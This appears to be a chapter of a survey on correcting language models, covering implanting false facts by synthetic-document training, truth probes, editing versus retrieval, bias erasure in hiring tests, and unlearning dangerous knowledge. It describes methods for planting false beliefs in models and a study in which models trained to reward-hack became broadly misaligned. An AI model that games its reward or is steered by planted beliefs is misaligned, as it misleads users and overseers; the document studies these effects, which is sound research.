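- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it.
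- Internal representation: the model's activations for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements.

They chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
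| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. They tried three ways of implanting the fact in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited the claims into the weights. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, then trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This last method doesn't involve finding where the model stores anything.

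One implanted fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the change generalized, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and document training affected answers to such questions for most facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

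Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models held a false fact after being given it in a prompt or trained on documents that stated it. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept to it, and some tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, the model used for that test. Models told to pretend that a fact was true answered direct questions as if it were, but the effect weakened when they had to examine their reasoning. The document-trained models were therefore probably doing more than pretending.

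Trained-in claims that contradicted basic knowledge remained brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

### Using a probe to check the correction

To test whether models represented implanted facts as true, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to those facts. After document training, the probe classed the implanted version of most facts as true and the original as false. It did the same after prompting, even though prompted models tended to drop the fact under pressure. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that an apparent truth direction can follow what the context calls for. Passing a standard truth probe is therefore not enough to show that a correction has worked.

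In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. A probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents, because some of those were true.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But after document training, they missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. This method therefore could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though it could still distinguish the egregious ones.

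A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. Still, the probe's results match the model's behaviour, since the least plausible facts were the easiest to detect and the least robust.

Interpretability was useful in this experiment for testing a change to the model, but the most successful method of making the change used no knowledge of the model's internals. The comparison with AlphaEdit isn't entirely fair, because AlphaEdit is meant for short facts that link a subject to an object, and Slocum and colleagues implanted whole narratives. However, giving AlphaEdit many more rewrites of each claim did not reliably help.

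When the total was fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from a wider range of prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect reasoning. It hardly mattered whether the documents cited well-known experts or invented ones. A belief usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Without precautions, document training also makes the model bring up the implanted fact when it isn't relevant. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate this problem by mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a marker before each synthetic document.

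All these experiments implant falsehoods, whereas a correction replaces a falsehood with the truth. Correcting a real error may be easier, because the true fact agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. But it may be harder if the training data often repeats the error.

### Beliefs that stay shallow or depend on the prompt

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a case where training on documents changed what models said but not the underlying association. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the task is scored. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers first trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, then taught them to do it.

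The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the later training prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations predictably but have unpredictable effects when they must override existing ones. Their experiment concerned an attitude more than a fact, but correcting a false belief also means overriding what a model has already learned. Good answers to direct questions would not show that the correction had worked.

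Document training also requires a separate run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in that part of the prompt before each document, and then tested the model on new facts. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

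The model did nearly as well as it did with ordinary document training on some tests of indirect reasoning, but it backed down more easily when a user disagreed. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on documents about a single fact had damaged.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they were about as weak for the false fact as for true facts.

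The researchers then added another training stage that rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the prompt as its source. This improved some behavioural scores, but the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before, which made the internal evidence more important. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. They intend the method for safety research, where a model needs to act as if an invented situation were real, not for correcting deployed models.

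### The case against editing models

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) give four main arguments against relying on editing to make language models factual, however well a particular method performs.

Language models are poor stores of facts. Their answers change with the wording of the question, related answers can contradict each other, and the models do badly on facts that rarely appear in the training data.

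The training objective is also poorly suited to correcting errors, because it teaches a model to continue text plausibly. If most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, the model would learn to write that too. Changing a fact also doesn't help when a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question, not name a different agency.

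There are also too many facts to correct them all. Pinter and Elhadad estimate from the number of entries in the database Wikidata that there are over 100 million notable facts, and many change every day. Someone has to choose which to correct, and that choice introduces bias. Obscure facts are at particular risk because an edit may change them without anyone testing for it.

Ripple effects make it very hard to update beliefs consistently. In systems that store beliefs as explicit logical statements, working out everything that should change can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Pinter and Elhadad infer that editing will at best keep a model's facts roughly consistent.

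They favour retrieval, in which a system looks up information in an outside source and gives it to the model with the question. A fact can then be corrected by updating a database, and the system can cite its source so that users can judge it. The results from RippleEdits support this proposal, because models got more of a fact's consequences right when the fact was in the prompt than when it was edited into their weights.

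Retrieval has its own weaknesses, some of which Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge. A model may ignore what it retrieves, and GPT-3 often gave outdated answers from its weights even when given current information. It can also be unclear whether a statement came from the source or from the weights. Slocum and colleagues found that models tended to abandon facts supplied only in a prompt when those facts were challenged. This suggests that a model may return to its old answer if a retrieved correction conflicts with something it learned thoroughly.

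A system that stores corrections outside the model must also decide when each one applies. Singh found that three common sets of test questions can't measure this. None of the 1,689 queries required the system to ignore its stored corrections to get the right answer, because every query asked for the edited fact. A system that applied its corrections far too widely could still do well on such a test.

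The NP-hardness objection seems weaker than the others. It concerns the worst case, and many edits have few consequences. Changing a database entry doesn't remove the difficulty, since something still has to work out what follows from the new entry. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a capable model can work out some of the consequences when it answers, whether the new fact is in its weights or its prompt.

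The objection about the number of facts is harder to answer. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating the documents for one fact. At that price, documents for 100 million facts would cost $8 billion before any training, and many of the facts would soon be out of date. Document training might make sense for a few stable, important corrections, but not for keeping a model up to date with the news.

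However, retrieval helps only if the system looks up the right fact. A model writing code for a smart oven might never search for the usual temperature for baking a cake, so if it has learned the wrong one, the error could end up in the code. Changing the model's weights is most useful for errors of this kind. Yang and colleagues got poor results but still think better methods for changing weights are worth developing. Pinter and Elhadad accept editing as a tool for studying how models work.

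## Bias: representing a group and using it in a decision

Suppose that a company uses a language model to screen job applicants, and the model receives the same résumé twice, once from Anna Baker and once from Adam Baker. The applicant's sex could make a difference at three points:

1. Group knowledge: the model's activations carry the information that Anna is a woman and Adam is a man.
2. Representational bias: that information changes how the model represents something else about the applicant, such as competence, although the résumés are identical.
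3. Behavioural bias: that information changes whether the model recommends an interview.

A model isn't unfair just because it represents which group a person belongs to. It has to track sex to choose between "he" and "she", so we should expect a probe to find sex in its activations. Representational bias doesn't always affect the decision. The model might represent Adam as more competent and still recommend both applicants, because both are well above the standard for the job. Behavioural bias can also occur when the model represents both applicants as equally competent, if sex affects the decision in some other way. An auditor who tests for group knowledge, representational bias or behavioural bias therefore can't infer whether the model has the other two.

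Jesse Vig and co-authors published an early causal study of such links in 2020. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". Then they replaced the activation of a neuron or attention head with its value from a prompt about a man, and measured how much the pronoun probabilities changed. If they changed, that neuron or head helped link the job title to the stereotyped pronoun. Researchers later used similar reasoning in causal tracing to look for where models store facts.

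### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for representational bias in three chat models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They calculated a direction e from the difference in average activations between sentences in which a user claims expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences from novices. A person's expertise score is the distance that the activation h, taken at the end of the text about that person, extends along e:

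E = h · e / ‖e‖

They first checked that the direction affects what the models write. They had GPT-5 generate 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations and steered the models along e while the models answered them. Steering up made the answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words, and steering down made them easier. Without steering, the score was higher for almost every occupation when users said they had a relevant job than when they named an unrelated one.

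The hiring test used 111 real résumés for an information technology job, with names changed to signal race and gender. The table shows how often each model answered "Yes" to hiring.

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering a model along the direction can clearly change its decisions, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to decide, because steering may move an activation much further than any résumé would. In Llama, the rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork, but steering down along those directions lowered its hiring rate only to 88.5% and 85.4%. The comparison is rough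 because the amount of steering may have differed.

### Whether the hidden differences are real

Fuentes and Mueller looked for group differences by adding a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each work question. In the main text, they report that Gemma 2 2B gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, and that the 9B model gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. They conclude that tests of a model's output underestimate the associations inside it.

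Their evidence for race and gender is too weak for this conclusion. In the caption to their main chart, they write that they saw no significant differences between gender and race groups. For the hiring test, they describe group differences in the internal signals that influence hiring, but in the appendix they report no significant differences in either hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the average score ranged only from 67.01 for Black men to 67.28 for White men. In the appendix, they also describe larger differences for some combinations of race and gender and within single occupations. The result may hold in those cases, but it's hard to rely on it for race or gender in general.

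The difference by income is clearer. The models wrote more complex answers for high-income users in most occupations, and an ordinary test of output would have caught this. The internal expertise score doesn't explain the difference well, since its high scores in Gemma 2 9B were for low-income users.

Another difficulty is that a prompt that says only "I'm a woman" doesn't specify the user's profession or education. Fuentes and Mueller call an attribute irrelevant to competence if it shouldn't change a rational assessor's estimate once both are held constant. If a user asks a carpentry question, a model might lower the expertise score because fewer women than men work as carpenters. That inference may be unfair to the user, but it isn't bias under their definition. Prompts that also state a relevant job are a better test, although they still leave out education. With these prompts, differences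 between groups usually shrank in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, and often grew in Gemma 2 9B. The 9B model would be the best candidate for representational bias if further tests showed that its differences weren't due to chance.

Their failure to find behavioural bias is also weak evidence that there was none. Each group had 111 résumés, and the 95% confidence interval for Black women in Gemma 2 2B ran from 37.6% to 56.1%. A test of this size could miss a real gap of several percentage points.

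### Gaps that appear under realistic conditions

A model can also seem unbiased because the test is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the hiring test that Fuentes and Mueller later based theirs on. They tested four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and several commercial ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law.

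When the prompt contained only a résumé and a short description of the task, the instructions seemed to work, and the open models' interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than 2%. Then the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Gaps reached 12% when averaged over the four instructions, and 15% for single combinations of model, context and instruction.

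Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the praise for diversity was removed from Meta's description of its culture, although that praise had seemed a likely cause. Fuentes and Mueller mention that training a model to behave well can sometimes produce bias opposite to the usual stereotype, which may have happened here.

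Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap when the prompt included Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither check found race or gender mentioned as a factor. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the explanations mentioned the applicant's race or gender.

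Someone who only read the explanations would have missed this bias. Changing the name on a résumé and comparing decisions was enough to find it, without access to the models' activations. Interpretability was useful for the next step, removing the gap.

### Erasing a group from the activations

Concept erasure alters activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer read a concept from them. For linear classifiers, a method called LEACE, by Nora Belrose and co-authors, does this exactly. It changes the activations as little as possible while making every group's average the same. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for men and women after the change, then

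μ_A = μ_B

Equal averages are enough to prevent any linear classifier from having a lower loss than the best constant guess, for cross-entropy and other convex losses. A linear classifier gives each activation x a score w · x + b, so its average score for a group with average activation μ is w · μ + b. When the average activations are equal, the average score is the same for men and women. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore can't raise the loss, and giving everyone the same score is a constant guess.

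The guarantee is limited to loss and does not cover accuracy. Suppose three men have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three women have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a rule that classifies everyone below zero as a man and everyone else as a woman is right for four of the six. A nonlinear classifier can sometimes do better. If the men's values are −1 and 1 and the women's are −3 and 3, both groups again average zero, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so in principle they could still use information that LEACE has hidden from every linear probe.

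Karvonen and Marks point out that erasure methods of this kind usually need labels for a concept at each token, which are often unavailable for current language models. They used a simpler technique, affine concept editing. It takes a direction u of length 1 along which the groups differ and moves every activation v to the midpoint b between them:

b = ½(μ_A · u + μ_B · u)

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

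For example, let u be the first axis, and let the two groups average 2 and −1 along it. The midpoint is 0.5. Activations of (3, 4) and (−2, 4) both become (0.5, 4), so the first coordinate no longer distinguishes the two people.

Ordinary ablation would set the first coordinate to zero instead. The difference is small in this example, but if the groups averaged 100 and 102, ablation would move every activation about 100 units from its usual range, while the midpoint edit would move a typical activation by only 1 unit. This may be why ablation left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the models' sensitivity may be related to their unusually large activations.

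The researchers calculated separate directions for race and gender at every layer and applied the edit at every token. They took the directions from invented scenarios rather than the résumés, to test whether the edit would work on new material. They also divided each coordinate of the difference between the groups by how much that coordinate normally varies, which reduced the damage to Gemma 3.

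Because of that rescaling, the edit doesn't fully meet LEACE's condition. For example, if the group averages differ by (2, 2) and the second coordinate varies twice as much as the first, then u points along (2, 1), and the averages still differ by (−0.4, 0.8) after the edit. A linear probe could probably still detect the group. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, and they don't claim to remove every trace of them.

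### How well the edit works, and what it costs

In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case and usually to below 1%. In settings where a model had shown no bias, its overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also helped when the résumé didn't state the group. The researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced the difference. Because the race direction came from unrelated scenarios, this reduction is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it, in Harding's sense. The original gap alone would be weaker evidence, since colleges also differ in prestige and the gap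 could have had another cause.

The cost varied more than the benefit. The table shows scores on MMLU, starting with the largest loss.

| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

A loss of 0.1 points hardly matters, but a company might hesitate over 3.7. The experiments covered only one field of work, two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. An earlier study cited by Karvonen and Marks erased race from two smaller models, but this cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompts changed. The method's success may therefore depend on the details.

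An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't edit its activations, but could submit each résumé several times, under the same set of names from different groups, and average the answers. This would remove any gap due to names, but it would cost more and would not help with other clues, such as colleges. Karvonen and Marks compared their edit only with written instructions, so it is unclear how much better it is than the best method that doesn't require access to activations.

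### Whether less awareness of race means less bias

The hiring results suggest that a model with less access to race will treat people more equally. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and less likely to cause offence. They measured bias in two ways:

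- Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for instance, "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet".
- Implicit prompts gave the model the words and asked it to pair them.

Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on implicit prompts, the model paired "black" with the negative word more often after alignment, 91.4% of the time compared with 64.1% before. Random pairing would give 50%.

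The researchers suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours, and tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. Then they calculated

race-blind score = increase in P("color") − increase in P("race")

A positive score means the activation pointed more towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). Before alignment, the model scored −0.022, close to neutral. When the prompts used names associated with a race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context made race clear.

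Making the aligned 8B model represent race reduced the bias. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the text "Race: black and white" lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. Changes to the early layers worked best. Sun and colleagues propose that the model activates the restraint it learned during alignment only when it represents the words as racial.

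The evidence for this restraint is incomplete. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so any restraint it had was weak even when the subject was plainly race. The answers in the fine-tuning examples also described racial disparities, such as in how employers enforce workplace policies, in addition to identifying a meaning. The model may therefore simply have learned to respond to such words with a statement about fairness.

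It is also debatable whether the implicit pairings are racial bias. A model that represents "black" as a colour and pairs it with "guilty" may be repeating an old association with darkness rather than one with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for harm to readers, but it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse. When the implicit prompts used names, 38.5% of the aligned 70B model's pairings were biased, which is below chance. This is consistent with the results of Karvonen and Marks, whose tested models tended to favour Black applicants.

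The two studies therefore don't directly conflict. In the hiring test, names or colleges indicated an applicant's race, which had some effect on the model's decisions, and removing race eliminated this effect. In the word test, the model interpreted an ambiguous word in its harmless sense, and supplying the racial sense changed its answer. Both results are consistent with the idea that representing race changes a model's behavior and that the change depends on the task.

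They do disagree about what developers should do in general. If some of a model's safeguards depend on recognising race, erasing race everywhere could weaken them. The model might, for example, fail to notice that a question relies on a racial stereotype. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on hiring and general knowledge, neither of which would reveal such a failure. A straightforward check would be to run the word-pairing and explicit prompts on a model with race edited out.

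### Editing bias into balance

Instead of altering activations on every run, a developer can change the weights. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small editor networks to produce weight changes that make a model equally likely to generate a stereotype and its opposite. One pair says that girls tend to be more "soft" than boys, or more "determined". The training loss is

L = KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_m before ‖ P_m after)

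KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. P_s, P_a and P_m are the probabilities the model gives to the stereotype, its opposite and a meaningless version, such as girls being more "fish" than boys. The first two terms push the probabilities of the stereotype and its opposite closer together, and the last is meant to preserve the model's general language ability.

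Editing reduced the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B preferred the gender stereotype from 72.3% to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. Earlier methods left it at 65% or higher. But the share of cases in which the model ranked a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one also fell, by 13.4 percentage points. The corresponding drops for race and religion were 11.8 and 10.0 points. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell less, from 70.0% to 65.2% on one reading test and by less than 2 points on two others. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on general abilities as little or none, which seems too generous for this model.

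The loss function may explain part of the damage. Its first two terms are satisfied if the stereotype and its opposite become equally unlikely, and the last term protects only the meaningless sentence. The loss function therefore doesn't directly prevent the sensible sentences from losing probability relative to the meaningless one.

### Reducing one bias and increasing another

Even a successful correction can have side effects on other groups. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two methods removed a bias direction from the activations, one in a single late layer and the other in the last five layers. The other two were BiasEdit and an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured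 all four kinds.

They scored each result with a measure that combines bias with coherence:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

SS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, and LMS is the percentage in which it prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one. A perfect model scores 100.

The score on the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores on the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements. Methods aimed at race, for example, lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20.

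A lower ICAT can reflect a loss of coherence rather than more bias. Suppose a model starts with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, which gives an ICAT of 72. If an intervention brings SS to exactly 50 but reduces LMS to 70, the model no longer prefers stereotypes, yet its ICAT falls to 70. Chand and colleagues did find cases where stereotyping itself increased on an untargeted dimension, but the 31.5% also includes losses of coherence. The test has only 78 items on religion, so those figures are unstable.

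BiasEdit reduced the preference for the targeted stereotype most often, in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied widely between models. The instruction reduced the preference in 45.0% of runs. Removing the direction did no better than the instruction, with a reduction in 42.5% of runs when it was removed from five layers and 35% when it was removed from one.

These poor results don't necessarily apply to the edit that Karvonen and Marks used. Chand and colleagues calculated a single direction from the final layer, using short pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and removed it only near the end of the network. By then a model may already have used the information. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, calculated a direction for each layer and edited every layer. But they didn't measure side effects on religion, age or disability, so their results for race and gender don't rule these out.

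Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to entanglement, the overlap between a model's representations of concepts such as race and religion. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) report something similar for the tendency to speak more positively about "us" than about "them". They gave four models prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", compared the probabilities of positive and negative next words, and estimated how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the difference.

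Prama and colleagues then disrupted the 1% of connections with the highest estimates. In Llama 3 8B, this cut the bias score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for randomly chosen connections. It also cut the model's score on a common-sense test by 54%. They conclude that the bias shares pathways with general language ability. But disrupting random connections cut the common-sense score by 50%, so most of the damage seems to come from disrupting that many connections, whichever ones they are. The experiment shows that this is a bad way to remove bias, but it gives little evidence about whether the bias is especially entangled with general language ability.

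Their results give another reason to distrust localization scores. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top 5% of connections eliminated at least 90% of the total estimated contribution to the bias, but disrupting them reduced the measured bias by only 5.7%. The important connections also changed with further training. None of Llama 3's top 300 connections for positive statements about "us" remained in the top 300 after fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias. A developer who edited such connections would have to find them again after every update.

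### Bias from correcting facts

Editing a model can affect some groups more than others, even when the edit has nothing to do with bias. Karina Halevy and co-authors examined this in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) by editing facts about people. They found that the edited models became less confident about the attributes of some groups, particularly Asian and African people. Editing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender could also damage the model's knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work.

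This could happen through spillover between similar keys, as in ROME. If a model has seen little text about people from some region, it might represent them with similar keys, and a correction to one person would disturb facts about many others. This explanation is untested here. Whatever the cause, an average score for side effects can look acceptable while most of the damage falls on one group, so developers should report side effects separately for each group.

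### Which uses of group information are unfair

Someone has to decide what counts as bias before using any of these methods. Karvonen and Marks want equal interview rates for identical résumés. Xu and colleagues want equal probability for a stereotype and its opposite, which is a different goal, since a model could meet it and still reject more women. Fuentes and Mueller stipulate that gender, race and income are irrelevant to competence. Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism that their benchmark reflects the norms of modern English-speaking cultures and that some of its supposed stereotypes are harmless or ambiguous.

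Interpretability can show that a model represents a patient as a woman and that this changes its advice, but not whether the change is right. In medicine, it often is. A model that helps a doctor investigate abdominal pain should consider pregnancy for some patients and not for others. If a developer moved the model's representation of every patient to the midpoint between male and female, the advice could become worse for everyone. Other medical uses are harder to judge, such as using race as a substitute for something a doctor could measure directly. In each case, a causal experiment would show only how much the attribute affected the output.

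Even in hiring, people may disagree about what counts as bias. Karvonen and Marks treat a gap that favours Black and female applicants as a bias to remove. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for past discrimination might not, and the law on this differs between countries. The edit can be adjusted to either view, because its target doesn't have to be the midpoint.

Whether a model should use a person's group depends on the task, which is an argument for corrections that a developer can switch on and off. A company could edit the model's activations when screening résumés and leave them unedited in a medical assistant built on the same model. An edit to the weights, such as one made with BiasEdit, would also affect tasks where the model should consider the group.

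## Dangerous knowledge: suppressed, removed or never learned

A developer who corrects a bias usually wants the model to keep the information about a person's group and stop misusing it. With knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, many developers want more than that. They want a model that doesn't have the information, whatever a user does to get it. A harmless fact can stand in for the dangerous ones here: the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948. A model that doesn't give this year when a user asks could be in any of three states:

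- Suppressed: the weights still carry the year, but it no longer appears in ordinary use. The model may refuse to answer, or its answer may come out garbled.
- Removed: the weights once carried the year and no longer do.
- Never learned: the training data left the year out, so the weights never carried it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning method. The method fully removes the fact if

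I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which an earlier section applied to activations through probes and which now applies to the weights. Imagine that the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that all the training data said so. After a true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which year the model had learned. The definition is useful only for facts that people can't guess, since anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out most years.

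The definition also excludes a false success in which a model learns to avoid the right answer, as may have happened in Guo and colleagues' basketball experiment. If the right answer is 1948 and the model always chooses 1949 when offered both years, its weights still depend on the truth, and a user who knows about the training can pick the other year.

Whether dangerous knowledge is suppressed, removed or never learned matters most when a model's weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, so suppression can be reasonable as one of several safeguards. Once people can download the weights, they can avoid those controls and train the model further, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that the abilities of open models tend to lag only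 six to twelve months behind those of closed ones.

### Whether a model's knowledge adds to the risk

Removing knowledge from a model is worthwhile only if that knowledge makes an attack more likely or more damaging. The most direct test compares people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of this kind, with independent assessment and an analysis plan that the researchers registered before seeing the results by group. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

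A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reports that among 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the laboratory tasks, although it modestly improved their intermediate progress. Two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, also found no significant advantage over having only the internet.

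This is good evidence that those models didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because a trial of 153 people could miss a moderate effect. The models are also more than a year old. Results differ for work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks in biology, in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

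Developers have taken precautions against this risk without claiming to have measured it. O'Brien and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI also classed its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

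Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers, and that organised groups can pool skills and equipment that a lone novice lacks. State programmes might gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement to them could matter more. It is still unclear how much an open model adds to what a determined person could find with a search engine. The premise therefore has reasonable support for planning and analysis, but much less for laboratory work.

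### What a multiple-choice test can show

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures dangerous knowledge with proxy questions, because researchers can't publish a test made of truly dangerous ones. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive. The work cost over $200,000.

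The team also tested the proxy with 122 biosecurity questions that it considered too sensitive to release. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for more dangerous questions of the same kind.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. This seems right. On another test, of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists working within their own specialities scored 22.1%, but as Chan and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the model could complete an experiment. Li and colleagues also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. This holds only if the model answers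 when it can, because a model that suppresses its knowledge will also get a low score.

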